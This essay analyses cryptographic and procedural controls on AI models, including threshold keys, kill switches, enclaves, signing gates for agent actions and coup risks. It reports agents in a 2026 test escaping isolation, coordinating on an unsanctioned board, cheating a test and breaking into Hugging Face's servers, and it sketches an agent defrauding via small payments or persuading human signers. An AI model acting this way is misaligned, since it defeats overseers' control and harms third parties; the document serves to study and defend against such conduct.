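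The developer can also respond to what customers do. If a user spends a week asking for help with ransomware, staff can close the account. If someone finds a way around a filter, staff can fix the filter for every customer the same afternoon. A locked copy on a customer's computer stays as it was when it was sold, unless the customer agrees to update it.

Customers lose some privacy and independence when a model runs only on its provider's servers. Cheng and colleagues object that providers can filter questions, alter answers or replace the model without asking, and that customers can't check which model they are using. A hospital also has to send its records to another company. Remote access is impractical for some uses, such as controlling a vehicle, because a distant server would respond too slowly.

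A working version of OML would answer only some of these objections. The hospital's records would stay on its own computers, but the hospital would still need a token from the model's owner for each question. An owner who went bankrupt or disliked the hospital could stop the model by issuing no more tokens.

Enclaves are another way to put a model on a customer's premises. Cheng and colleagues ruled them out for large models because they thought suitable graphics processors weren't available, but such processors are now available. However, the customer would own the machine and could attack the hardware directly. That risk might be acceptable with a hospital that has a reputation to protect, but it would not be with an anonymous buyer.

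### What an authorised user asks

A key controls who can use a model, but not what they do with it. Even when the cryptography works as intended, someone can buy a licence in their own name and ask for help with a phishing campaign, or steal the login of a customer with a good record.

In an OML system, the owner approves each question separately, but he receives only its fingerprint, which is supposed to hide the question from him. He can check that the customer has paid, but not whether the customer is asking about vaccines or nerve gas. To check that, he would have to read the question, and the customer would lose the privacy that was the reason for running the model locally.

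Preventing this kind of misuse requires measures that depend on the content of a request. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes training a model to refuse harmful requests, or suppressing its dangerous abilities so that it can't answer them. A developer following this approach would justify releasing a model by showing either that it lacks dangerous abilities or that these safeguards reduce the risk enough.

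Access control is useful here mainly because it keeps the safeguards in place. Like SpanKey's lock, refusal training usually leaves the ability in the weights, and further training can bring it back. Users who have the weights can therefore train the refusals away, while those who can only send questions to a server have to get around them with prompts.

Keys can also limit who gets a version with fewer restrictions. A developer might let vetted security researchers use a model that looks for weaknesses in software, and give everyone else a version that refuses to. This reduces the number of people who could misuse the less restricted version, but the protection still depends on how well the developer vets the researchers and whether they keep their passwords secure.

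### When the provider can't read the requests

When homomorphic encryption or an enclave hides customers' questions, the model's own refusals still work, but the provider can't notice repeated attempts to get past them. Suppose a harmful request gets past the refusals once in a thousand tries. Someone who rephrases it a thousand times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Staff on an ordinary server would probably notice long before then, but if the requests were encrypted, they would see only that one customer was sending many of them. A customer could also split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, and nobody could see that the questions were related.

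One remedy is to run a misuse filter under the same encryption. The filter would produce an encrypted 1 for an acceptable request and an encrypted 0 for any other, and the server would multiply the model's answer by this number. A customer who made a forbidden request would decrypt the answer and get only zeros. The provider would learn nothing about the request, so it wouldn't know which accounts to close for misuse.

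The filter's delay would be tolerable compared with the model's own, because the filter only has to read the prompt once, not write an answer. With Fan and colleagues' system, even a filter as large as Llama 3 8B would need only minutes for a short prompt. A filter that also checked the answer would have to process that too.

To act against the customer, the provider needs to know the filter's result, but only the customer can decrypt it, and he could lie about it. Functional encryption, which Sora and Enrico planned to develop in 2025, could solve this. It allows a key that reveals only the result of one particular calculation on encrypted data. In their example, a user wants a stranger to carry out a financial transaction only if it meets certain conditions, without the stranger learning what she intends. The provider could have a key that reveals only whether a prompt passed the filter.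 Somebody other than the customer would have to issue that key, because a dishonest customer could supply one for a filter that accepts everything.

The small obfuscated program in Sora and Enrico's plan could also enforce the filter. Customers would encrypt their questions with a public key whose matching secret key existed only inside that program. The program would decrypt an answer only after checking a proof that the server had run the filter and that the request had passed. PSE scheduled the first work on checking such proofs for the last quarter of 2026, so this is still a research plan that providers cannot yet install.

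An enclave could run a filter on readable text today with little overhead, and report only the accounts that repeatedly fail it. Customers would need to know what the filter looks for. A one-bit verdict reveals very little about a single prompt, but a filter that secretly searched for criticism of the government could use that bit to identify the critics among the provider's customers. Publishing the filter would let customers check it, but would also help criminals practise getting past it.

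## Shared keys and misuse by the controlling party

Locks and filters restrict outsiders, but whoever holds the secret key can still use the model however they like. If the lock works, nobody else has a comparable model to use against the key holder. Suppose one executive holds the only key to a model that can find flaws in any computer system. The lock stops thieves from using the model, but it also stops the people who would have to repair those flaws before the executive exploits them.

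### What the key holder could do

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could seize a state, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people, such as soldiers who can refuse to shoot and officials who can refuse to carry out orders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also warns that a dictator would no longer need a coalition of supporters if AI that obeyed him could run the state.

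Forethought describes three ways the people who control an AI system could misuse it. A president might insist that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief, even when his orders are illegal. The head of an AI company might order his AI engineers to make the next model secretly loyal to him. Each model could then build the same loyalty into its successor, and the army might eventually buy one of them. Or a few people might have sole access to a model far better than any human at hacking, weapons design and political strategy.

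Encryption would be very effective at keeping that last kind of access exclusive. Forethought argues that if many people had the same capabilities, they could keep each other in check. But giving everyone a dangerous model would also help terrorists, so Forethought recommends sharing such capabilities with several trusted bodies, including auditors, government safety institutes and different branches of government.

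*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated access doesn't by itself lead to catastrophe. Anyone who predicts one has to explain why courts, elections and other ways of correcting abuses would fail. Forethought's explanation is that machines would replace the people who now refuse illegal orders. But this assumes that AI systems surpass top human experts and, for two of the three routes it describes, that armies and governments already rely on them.

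A milder version of the problem already exists. In 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to its own staff, a few customers and its Project Glasswing partners, such as Apple and JP Morgan Chase, which use it to find and fix flaws in their software. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* considers the restriction sensible but objects that one private company decides which infrastructure to protect and whom to trust, without agreed rules.

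A model might refuse to help with a coup. *PowerBench* (2026) measures how much language models help users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on who the user is. But refusals mainly restrict people who can't change the model. According to Forethought, employees of AI companies already use versions with few restrictions, and a chief executive could demand one that nobody monitors. A safeguard can limit the chief executive only if they can't remove it alone.

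### Decrypting with three keys out of five

Threshold decryption gives each of n people a share of the secret key, and at least m of them must take part to decrypt anything. With five holders and a threshold of three, each share can be a point on a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

The holders never have to reassemble the key. Suppose they work modulo 11, the secret key is 3, and the shares lie on the parabola 3 + 2x + 2x². The first three holders, at x = 1, 2 and 3, have the shares 7, 4 and 5. To encrypt the message 6, the sender picks a random number, 4, and adds 4 times the key to the message. That gives 18, or 7 modulo 11, so the ciphertext is the pair (4, 7).

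To decrypt it, each of the three holders multiplies his share by 4 and announces the result. The results are 6, 5 and 9, and anyone can combine them:

3 × 6 − 3 × 5 + 9 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11.

Subtracting 1 from 7 gives the message, 6. In this toy version, anyone could divide the announced 6 by 4 and learn the first holder's share, so real schemes add random noise to each announcement.

If the controlling party creates the key and hands out the shares, it can keep the whole key and ignore the holders. The holders can prevent this by creating the key together, as a random total that none of them knows, the way Terrisse's three parties create their random numbers.

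### Choosing the threshold

If using a model requires three of five key holders, any three who conspire can misuse it. If any three are ill, in prison or unwilling, no one can use it, because only two remain. A holder under threat could contribute to either outcome, depending on whether the person threatening him wants the model running or stopped. In general, when m of n holders are required, m can misuse the model and n − m + 1 can block its use.

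Suppose each of the five has a 10% chance of joining a plot and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable when someone legitimately needs the model.

| Holders needed to decrypt | Chance that enough join a plot | Missing holders that block the model | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 3 | 0.86% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

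Raising the threshold of key holders who must consent makes misuse less likely but makes it more likely that legitimate use will be blocked. A laboratory that wants a few answers from a dangerous model can accept a high threshold, since a block only delays its work. If hospitals depend on the model every day, a block could kill people, and if all five holders must consent, any one of them could demand a ransom.

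Adding holders can reduce both risks at once. With eleven holders and a threshold of six, the chance of either failure falls to about 0.03%.

But these figures assume that the holders decide independently. If all five live in one country and there is a 2% chance that its government orders them to cooperate, the risk of misuse with a threshold of three rises from 0.86% to 2.8%. Raising the threshold to five only lowers it to 2%. Moving some holders abroad would then help more than raising the threshold.

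*PowerBench* cites a 2026 definition by Stead and Hobbs, who divide extreme concentration of power into acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment. Shared keys can help mainly with acquisition, because someone who already controls the police and the courts can find the key holders and force them to cooperate.

### A kill switch made of keys

*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a LessWrong post, proposes training and running a powerful AI entirely under homomorphic encryption and dividing the key among holders who don't know one another. The scheme is symmetric, meaning the same key encrypts and decrypts, so at least m of the n holders must take part both to encrypt a question for the AI and to decrypt its answer.

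The key holders monitor the AI's inputs and outputs. If they see bad behaviour, they destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible. If a quorum requires three of five shares, destroying three is enough, and the AI would then be permanently unable to understand or influence the world.

The proposal is aimed at a misbehaving AI and at thieves, but the holders could refuse a president or a chief executive in the same way. Refusing is safer than destroying shares, because the holders can reverse a refusal if they were wrong. Destruction is also hard to verify. A holder could claim to have destroyed his share but keep a copy, and three holders who did this could later use the model in secret.

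The proposer wanted an obfuscated program to combine the shares so that nobody would see the whole key. No such program is practical yet, but decrypting answers doesn't require one, because threshold decryption works without combining the shares.

One reader replied that a shutdown switch for the server room, with keys for N people, would do nearly the same thing, and that the switch "was never the weak part". The AI could persuade everyone that it was benevolent until they used it to run the world, or it could threaten the key holders, the electricity company and the owner of the building. Another reader pointed out that people have to see the decrypted output to notice a problem, which makes them easier to attack than the encryption.

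The proposer agreed that humans were the weakest link and called the scheme a marginal improvement over a physical switch. He argued that a thief could copy an ordinary model from a switched-off server and run it elsewhere, but could not use an encrypted copy without the shares. He added that anonymous holders are harder to threaten, and that turning physical keys would slow the model down more and reveal who holds them. He also said that people could use both the scheme and a physical switch.

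His strongest point is about copies, and it also applies to the controlling party. An executive who owns the building can rewire a switch or carry a disk to another site, but he can't decrypt the model alone if he has never had the whole key. The argument about speed is weaker because most of the delay comes from people deciding what to approve.

The key holders' anonymity could even help a dishonest controlling party. The post lists the choice of holders as an unsolved problem. If the controlling party chooses them, it knows who they are, and it could appoint five of its own employees, or one employee under five names, without anyone outside being able to tell.

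### Keys held by nations or institutions

In *FHE Can't Save Us*, Jaworski suggests known holders instead, such as representatives of different countries or institutions. The parties would split the inputs among themselves and use secure multi-party computation to train and test the AI, so none of them would see the whole process. If the AI passed the safety requirements, at least m parties would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the result.

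The key holders could also run the computers, or a separate group could. Jaworski thinks separate groups would be more difficult to coordinate, but also harder for any one party to control. He expects multi-party computation to make homomorphic encryption roughly another hundred times slower, which would make the scheme even less practical.

Publicly known key holders can answer to a parliament or a court, and the public can see whether they are independent of one another. But everyone also knows whom to bribe or threaten. Countries that hold keys may also have reasons to cooperate against others. For example, three allied governments out of five could approve a model that spies on the other two, and the cryptography would not stop them because three approvals are enough.

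Jaworski's quorum also has much less control after its decision than the holders of the kill switch. Once the quorum decrypts the finished AI, it can't reverse the release, and whoever receives the readable weights can run and alter them without the quorum's further approval.

### What the holders agree to

The holders of the kill switch would have to approve every question and answer. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues timed a joint approval in a 2024 test by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). Preparing and approving one computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that was spent on the data transfer and the computation itself.

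At that pace, one group of holders could approve about 51 computations in 24 hours. They would get faster with practice, but not by enough for a widely used model. If a model gave a million answers a day and three holders each spent one minute on every answer, approval would take 50,000 hours of work a day, or more than 6,000 people working full time.

The alternative, approving a whole deployment once, removes the delay, but the key holders then have no say when the controlling party uses the approved model for something else. The controlling party could use a model approved for summarising intelligence reports to rank journalists by how much trouble they cause.

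Key holders could instead approve a particular program that uses the model. This works well for a safety test, where the questions are fixed and only the scores come out, but badly for a general assistant, because the same program answers questions about vaccines and about rigging an election.

Another compromise is an approval that expires, for example after a week. If the key holders learned of misuse, they could refuse to renew the approval, so the misuse would last days instead of years. To detect misuse, they need records that the controlling party can't edit. The controlling party must also be unable to take a readable copy of the model during that week.

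An automatic check could examine every request and involve the key holders only when one looks suspicious. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann recommend this kind of monitoring, in which people see information only when it meets criteria everyone agreed on beforehand. For a powerful model, the check would need criteria that can detect a coup in its early stages. Forethought warns that some of the work involved in a coup looks like legal lobbying, and that misuse may become visible only over many sessions.

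### The readable copy

All of these arrangements fail if the controlling party kept an unencrypted copy of the model. It could let the key holders supervise the encrypted model in public while running the unencrypted copy elsewhere.

Inspecting the encrypted model can't prove that this didn't happen. Forethought recommends hashing the weights immediately after training and storing the hash in several safe places. The hash would later show whether anyone had changed the weights, but not whether anyone had copied them, because copying a file doesn't change its hash.

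The kill-switch proposal avoids the problem by encrypting the model from the start of training, so a readable copy never exists. Current homomorphic encryption is far too slow for this.

Training inside enclaves is more realistic. The holders would first create a public key together, then approve a training program that saves the weights only after encrypting them with that key. Attestation and published source code would show that this program was running and had no other way to save the weights.

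That would be good evidence about one training run, as long as nobody broke into the hardware. But a controlling party with enough processors could train the same model again elsewhere. To rule that out, outsiders would need to account for its computing power. Forethought recommends that AI developers report how they use theirs, but such reports would help only if inspectors could check them against the machines. The controlling party could also train an imitation on the approved model's answers.

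A developer therefore can't prove mathematically that no readable copy exists. Inspectors could at best make a hidden copy hard to create and likely to be discovered. They would also have to start before training, because a developer can't produce evidence against a hidden copy for a model it already has.

### Two-person rules at AI developers

AI developers already use simpler forms of shared control. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems, and that employees instead ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights among more than 100 security controls.

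Requiring two people to approve access prevents one engineer from quietly copying a model, and it is fast enough for everyday work. But both people work for the same company, and an executive who can dismiss one can usually dismiss the other. If any one of fifty coworkers can give the second approval, the executive only has to find one who will comply.

Anthropic wrote that its controls were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than states. Its security policy for that level of protection explicitly did not cover insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process weights. A chief executive is very likely to be such an insider. Forethought wants security that would also stop senior executives, for example by requiring several people to approve unrestricted use of a model and by dividing the stages of development among separate teams.

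Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated in October 2026, plans central records of all critical AI development by January 2027. AI would search these records for suspicious behaviour by employees or by other AI systems. This could expose an executive who tampered with a model, provided he couldn't alter the records or dismiss the people who read them. Anthropic also shares an unredacted version of the roadmap with all full-time staff, its board and a separate trust, so more people could notice if the company quietly dropped a safeguard.

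Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. They would be harder for an executive to pressure than employees are. But seeing misuse wouldn't let them block it, as holding a required key would, and no major developer seems to have given outsiders such a key to a model in everyday use.

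### Joint evaluation of a secret model

The closest existing practice to shared keys is a safety test that needs the consent of both the model's owner and an outside evaluator. A 2024 test of this kind used GPT-2, a public model, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither side used anything confidential.

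That changed in 2026, when Google let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, against unpublished questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. One party starts an enclave, and both check its attestation. Google uploads the weights and the code that runs them, while the evaluator uploads the questions and the code that scores the answers. Nothing runs until both have approved the code, and the enclave shuts down afterwards. The party that started the enclave has one extra power, to switch it off.

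Each side may also want to hide parts of its code. The software restricts these hidden parts to an approved list of functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute ran one test, and Singapore's AI safety institute ran another on harmful content in a local context.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that the cloud provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break this secrecy, but that claim is too strong, because the TEE.fail attack needs only physical access to the machine. Google was also the cloud provider in this pilot, so the evaluators were protecting their questions from the company that owned the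 building housing the machines. The 2024 test ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side, and that arrangement is better if the model's owner is the party under suspicion.

The pilot shows that two organisations can govern one computation jointly without revealing their secrets to each other. The evaluators gained no control over Gemini, because Google kept the weights on its own servers and could use them as before. NIST is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

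### Hiding the controller from inspectors

Encryption can also protect a controlling party from the people who are supposed to supervise it. Suppose a government rents a data centre to train a model that is secretly loyal to the president. If the training runs in enclaves, the cloud company can't read the data or the weights. A visiting inspector can measure electricity use and count processors, but can't tell this project from medical research.

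Inspectors could demand attestation and permit only approved programs. That would keep unknown programs from running, but a secret loyalty lies in the weights and the training data, and an ordinary training program would produce it if given the wrong examples. The Google pilot's restrictions on hidden code don't help either, because they only stop code from leaking data, and a disloyal model can consist entirely of permitted additions and multiplications.

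Forethought therefore wants auditors to have access to a model's internals, its training data and preferably the full history of the training code. A controlling party could refuse, saying the material is too sensitive to leave the enclave. Joint evaluation partly answers this excuse, since inspectors can run their tests on the material without copying it. The tests also stay secret, so the controlling party can't train the model to pass them.

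The president could still submit a harmless model for inspection and use another one. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. If outsiders could run such a check, they could check whether the model answering the president's questions is the one that passed inspection, but only on the systems they know about.

Encrypted records could make supervision more acceptable to both sides. Every use of the model would add an entry that only a quorum of inspectors could decrypt, and only for an agreed reason. The controlling party couldn't read its critics' entries, and no single inspector could browse state secrets.

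Peterson and colleagues describe an early attempt at something similar. William Binney, a senior official at the American National Security Agency, started a surveillance system called ThinThread that automatically encrypted data about individuals. Analysts could decrypt it only if a judge found probable cause to connect the person with a serious crime. The programme ended shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its eventual replacement was a similar system without filtering or encryption.

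## Signed actions and autonomous action by the model

An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands. Key holders can keep the model from starting, but they can't supervise everything it does as an agent. Encrypting the weights doesn't limit what the agent does either. Its commands must be decrypted before they take effect, but with a useful agent, a program decrypts the commands automatically, perhaps thousands of times a day.

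An agent also needs credentials. A common kind is an access token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission from anyone who presents it. An agent can use the token its company gave it for ordinary work to rent extra servers nobody asked for, and the cloud provider sees a valid request.

If the agent copies its encrypted weights to those servers, an attestation check can prevent the copy from getting the decryption key, but the original keeps running with all the access the company gave it.

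The alternative is to require signatures on the agent's actions, so that a payment, command or message takes effect only if a separate program, called a gate, has signed it. The gate compares each request with fixed rules and signs the ones that pass. The agent can't produce the signature itself because only the gate holds the secret key.

### A signature for one payment

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, up to $1,000 per transfer.

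1. The agent sends the gate a request with the payee, the amount and a serial number.
2. The gate checks the amount. If it is $1,000 or less, the gate calculates a hash of the request and signs the hash with its secret key.
3. The bank checks the signature with the gate's public key. It pays only if the signature fits the request and the serial number is new.

In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme, the public key is the number 55 with the exponent 3, and the secret key is the exponent 27. If the hash of a $500 transfer is 9, the gate calculates the signature as 9²⁷ modulo 55, which is 4. The bank then calculates 4³ = 64, which is 9 modulo 55. This matches the hash, so the signature is valid.

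If the agent changes the amount to $5,000, the hash might become 12. The signature 4 would no longer be valid, because the new request needs the signature 23. With such small numbers, the agent could find 23 by trying all 55 possibilities, or work out the secret exponent by factoring 55 into 5 × 11. Real RSA keys use numbers with hundreds of digits, which nobody knows how to factor on today's computers.

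The serial number is necessary because anyone can copy a signature. Without the number, the agent could send the bank the same signed $500 transfer a hundred times.

### The Governable AI framework

The attack on HAWK refutes Wang and colleagues' claim that an AI could only search for the key, but they also give a detailed design for such a gate, which they call the rule enforcement module. It sits between the AI and the machinery the AI controls, and it passes on each command, replaces it with a permitted one or rejects it. In a self-driving car, for example, a rule might set a maximum steering angle for each speed. If the AI commands a sharper turn, the module substitutes the maximum angle.

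Experts write the governance rules in something close to ordinary language, and an interpreter inside the module translates them into formal rules. These can't involve probabilities or recursion, which makes it practical to check every path through them. Wang and colleagues suggest building on existing rule software such as CLIPS, which NASA developed.

An authorised person then signs the rules on a terminal that has no network connection and is switched off between uses. The secret key never leaves a USB device. The design can also require signatures from m of n people, such as a majority of a parliament. The module loads only rules with a valid signature.

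The module runs on a trusted platform, a computer with a security chip that checks the computer's software as it starts. The computer won't load the module if the module's hash doesn't match the signed hash.

Wang and colleagues use signatures for the rules and the software, but not for individual commands. In their car, the motors connect directly to the controller that runs the module, and the operating system blocks every other program from using that connection. A bank that receives instructions over the internet has no such direct connection, so it needs a signature on each transfer.

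### What the framework assumes

The framework's threat model assumes an extreme case in which the AI wants a catastrophe and knows the complete design and every vulnerability in it. Wang and colleagues also assume that the AI runs on a separate device from the system it controls, that it can attack only through software and networks, and that people can write rules that would keep the system from threatening society if the module always enforced them.

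They list nine ways the protection could fail, including bugs in the module, a leaked key and an attack on the operating system, and argue that their design blocks each one or that their assumptions exclude it. The argument about the operating system is weak because the security chip's check, like attestation, shows which version the computer started, not whether an AI could exploit a flaw in it. The prototype uses Linux. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) mentions Copy Fail, a recently disclosed Linux flaw that could give an attacker higher privileges and had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. A version of Linux with that flaw would have passed the signature check.

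Wang and colleagues also give a formal proof that every command reaching the machinery is acceptable. Most of the proof shows that the module and rules in use are the ones people signed. It then concludes that the commands are acceptable by assuming that suitable rules exist and that people signed them. The proof also assumes that checking a signature gives back the signed hash, as in the toy example. This is true of RSA, but the check in ECDSA and Ed25519, which they also recommend, returns only whether the signature is valid. The proof is easy to repair for these two schemes, but its assumption about the rules is not easy to fix.

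Some of the rules also depend on information that a simple module can't obtain on its own. "Brake when there is an obstacle" is easy to write, but recognising a child in a camera image takes another AI system, and the module has to rely on that system's answer. Allen and colleagues point out a similar limit for trusted computers that fetch data from the web. These computers can guarantee that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is correct.

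### The prototype

To test the module, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plan routes across grids with blocked squares. They made ten random maps of each size and tested each map ten times.

| Map size | Success rate, AI alone | Success rate, AI with the module |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 | 70% | 100% |
| 7 × 7 | 10% | 100% |

When the AI chose a blocked square, the module returned an error explaining the problem and let it try again until it made a legal move. The improvement comes from this feedback and the extra attempts as well as from blocking bad moves. The task was also easy and the AI's mistakes were unintentional, so the results provide little evidence about how the module would work against an AI trying to defeat it.

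Wang and colleagues also altered the module and a rule file, and Linux did not load either. A separate program also failed to bypass the module and reach the controls. These tests confirm that standard protections work against simple attacks, but the threat model requires much more than that.

### Proving that a gate follows its rules

Moon and Varshney try to remove one source of failure, bugs in the gate itself. They study agent frameworks, the software that receives a model's chosen action and carries it out. They assume the model may return any value that the framework accepts as an action, rather than trying to predict what it will return. The proof checker Dafny must then confirm that the framework follows its policy for every sequence of these values.

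The proof compares the real program's logic with a simpler model of a safe system. The two must start in matching states. From any matching pair, and for any incoming action, the program's next step must match a permitted step of the model and lead to another matching pair. If these conditions hold, the program matches the model for any number of steps.

Suppose the payment gate also has a daily limit of $5,000. It keeps a running total and signs a transfer only if the total would stay within the limit. If the programmer forgot about negative amounts, the agent could send $5,000 and then request a transfer of −$4,000. The bank would ignore it, but the gate's total would fall to $1,000, leaving room for another $4,000. A tester might never try a negative number, but an attempt to prove that the company never pays out more than $5,000 a day would fail at this step.

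Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework with four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only in one folder, use only listed tools and take a limited number of steps. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run.

The guarantee doesn't weaken as the AI gets smarter, because the proof never relies on the AI being limited. But Moon and Varshney state several things that it leaves out:

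- It covers only effects that go through the framework. If the agent has another way to reach the network, or can exploit a flaw in the operating system or hardware, the proof doesn't apply.
- It covers only the written policy, which may omit something important.
- It doesn't cover whether the agent's messages are true, deceptive or manipulative.
- It doesn't cover timing, side channels or programs that interfere with each other by running at the same time.

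The guarantee is also weaker when the list of permitted actions includes broad ones. "Read a file in this folder" has a limited effect, but "run this command" could do almost anything, so a framework that permits it gains little from the proof. Many useful agents, including those that write software, need such an action.

The method doesn't use cryptography, but it would combine well with signatures. The signature would show the bank that the gate had approved a transfer, and the proof would show that the gate approves only what its policy permits.

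### Security as a game for agents

Moon and Varshney prove that a gate follows whatever policy it is given. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) ask how to define a secure agent, and borrow the guessing games that cryptographers use to define secure encryption.

In their game, the attacker chooses the user's request and, in some versions, other material the agent reads, such as a web page. The attacker may also be able to see the weights or tamper with the training data. The system then produces a result, which for an agent is a program to execute. A valid result is correct, useful and harmless, and the attacker wins if the result is invalid.

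Because AI systems also fail without an attacker, the definition subtracts ordinary failures. If the system gives a valid result with probability p when nobody interferes, the attacker's advantage is

(probability of an invalid result under attack) − (1 − p).

If an agent fails 2% of the time normally and 30% of the time under attack, the attacker's advantage is 0.28. Villa and colleagues call p the system's completeness. Completeness matters because a payment agent that rejected every request would never pay a thief but would be useless.

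Villa and colleagues acknowledge that no program can decide which results are valid. The definition helps people state what a design is supposed to achieve, but they can't use it to calculate an agent's score unless they find another way to judge the results.

Villa and colleagues suggest splitting the task between a "creative" system that proposes a result and a "boring" one that accepts or rejects it. They prove that if each part meets its own definition of completeness and security, so does the combination. But they expect that the boring part may have to be about as complex as the creative one. It would then be much harder to prove correct than Wang and colleagues' simple module.

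Their attacker is also always someone other than the model. The game covers a criminal who hides instructions in an invoice, but to cover an agent that pursues its own goals, the definition would have to let the model be the attacker.

### Three things the payment agent might try

The company's payment agent shows what signatures can and can't prevent. In this version, the gate limits each transfer to $1,000 but has no daily limit.

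| What the agent does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Requests a transfer of $50,000 | The gate doesn't sign it, so the bank doesn't pay |
| Requests sixty transfers of $900 to a fraudster's account | The gate signs all sixty, and the company loses $54,000 |
| E-mails customers to say that the company has a new bank account | The gate never receives a request, and the customers' money goes to the wrong account |

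The signature requirement blocks the $50,000 transfer, however clever the agent is and whatever reasons it gives, as long as the agent can't get the key, forge a signature or change the rules.

In the second case, every step is permitted. Villa and colleagues describe the same weakness in Conseca, a system that writes a new policy for each task and then checks the agent's actions one at a time. An agent under an attacker's control could predict the policy and choose a series of harmless-looking steps that together cause harm.

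A daily limit of $5,000 would allow the agent only five $900 transfers a day. Transferring $54,000 would then take twelve days, and an accountant might notice in time. A list of approved payees would block all transfers to the fraudster's account, but the company would need a safe way to add new suppliers.

Other systems that Villa and colleagues review offer partial remedies. FIDES labels data by how trustworthy its source is, so a rule could forbid using an account number that came from an unverified e-mail. ControlValve checks that an agent's actions follow a permitted sequence, so a company could require the agent to find a matching purchase order before each payment. But a language model defines the permitted sequences and may allow too much.

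The payment gate does not cover e-mails to customers. The company could send all e-mail through a second gate that blocks messages containing an unfamiliar account number, but the agent might then ask customers to telephone an accomplice, who would read them the number. A rule can reliably check a message's recipients and attachments, but not whether the message is honest.

### Who writes the rules

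Wang and colleagues want the rules written by specialists and public bodies, such as a transport agency for self-driving cars. They treat the quality of the rules as a matter of governance, outside the scope of their framework. This is more reasonable for cars, which already have traffic laws, than for an office agent that pays bills, writes contracts and answers complaints, because nobody has a complete list of what such an agent must not do.

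If only the controlling party can sign the rules, the gate restrains the agent but not its owner. Requiring several signers has the same benefits and weaknesses as splitting a model's key.

Companies may be tempted to let AI write the rules, because writing precise rules is tedious. When Moon and Varshney did this, the AI writing the specification in one test noticed that a standard template didn't fit the program and left one of the template's fields empty. The safety rule for that field was then true only because there was nothing to check, like a proof that every recorded payment is under $1,000 in a system that doesn't record payments. The specification still passed all three of their automatic quality tests. The AI doesn't seem to have intended any harm, but an AI that did could use the same kind of gap.

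### Persuading the human signer

The company will sometimes need to pay more than $1,000, and an employee can sign those payments. Wang and colleagues are sceptical of human supervision because a person needs at least a tenth of a second to react, while a processor can execute billions of instructions a second. Requiring a signature beforehand solves this problem because the payment can't go through until the employee signs.

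An employee who must sign an AI agent's actions usually decides based on information from the agent. Suppose the agent requests $40,000 for a replacement machine and attaches an invoice, a photograph of the broken machine and a warning that production will stop tomorrow. The signature proves that the employee approved the payment, but not that the machine is broken.

The gate can at least show the payee and amount directly from the request, so that the agent can't display one payment and submit another. The employee can also call the supplier at a number from the company's own records. This takes time, so someone who receives two hundred requests a day will probably stop calling.

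People who sign rules get fewer requests than people who sign individual payments, so an agent has fewer chances to persuade them, but each mistake does more damage. The company loses $40,000 if the agent persuades an employee to sign one bad payment, but if it persuades the rule signers that the $1,000 limit is obsolete, every later payment goes through without human approval.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

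In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack software and had switched off some of its usual safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work in its own isolated virtual computer. The agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then used exposed login credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to break into its systems.

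METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation organisation, carried out the investigation with a contractor for Redwood Research. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary that the agents found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make its scorer accept the result.

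Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models hacked real systems during testing too.

It is unclear from the accounts whether cryptographic controls would have changed the outcome, so any answer is an inference. Encrypting the weights almost certainly wouldn't have, because OpenAI was running the model deliberately and the test required software to read and carry out the model's commands. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* reports that OpenAI encrypted the model after the incident and cut off researchers' access, which makes the model harder to run again.

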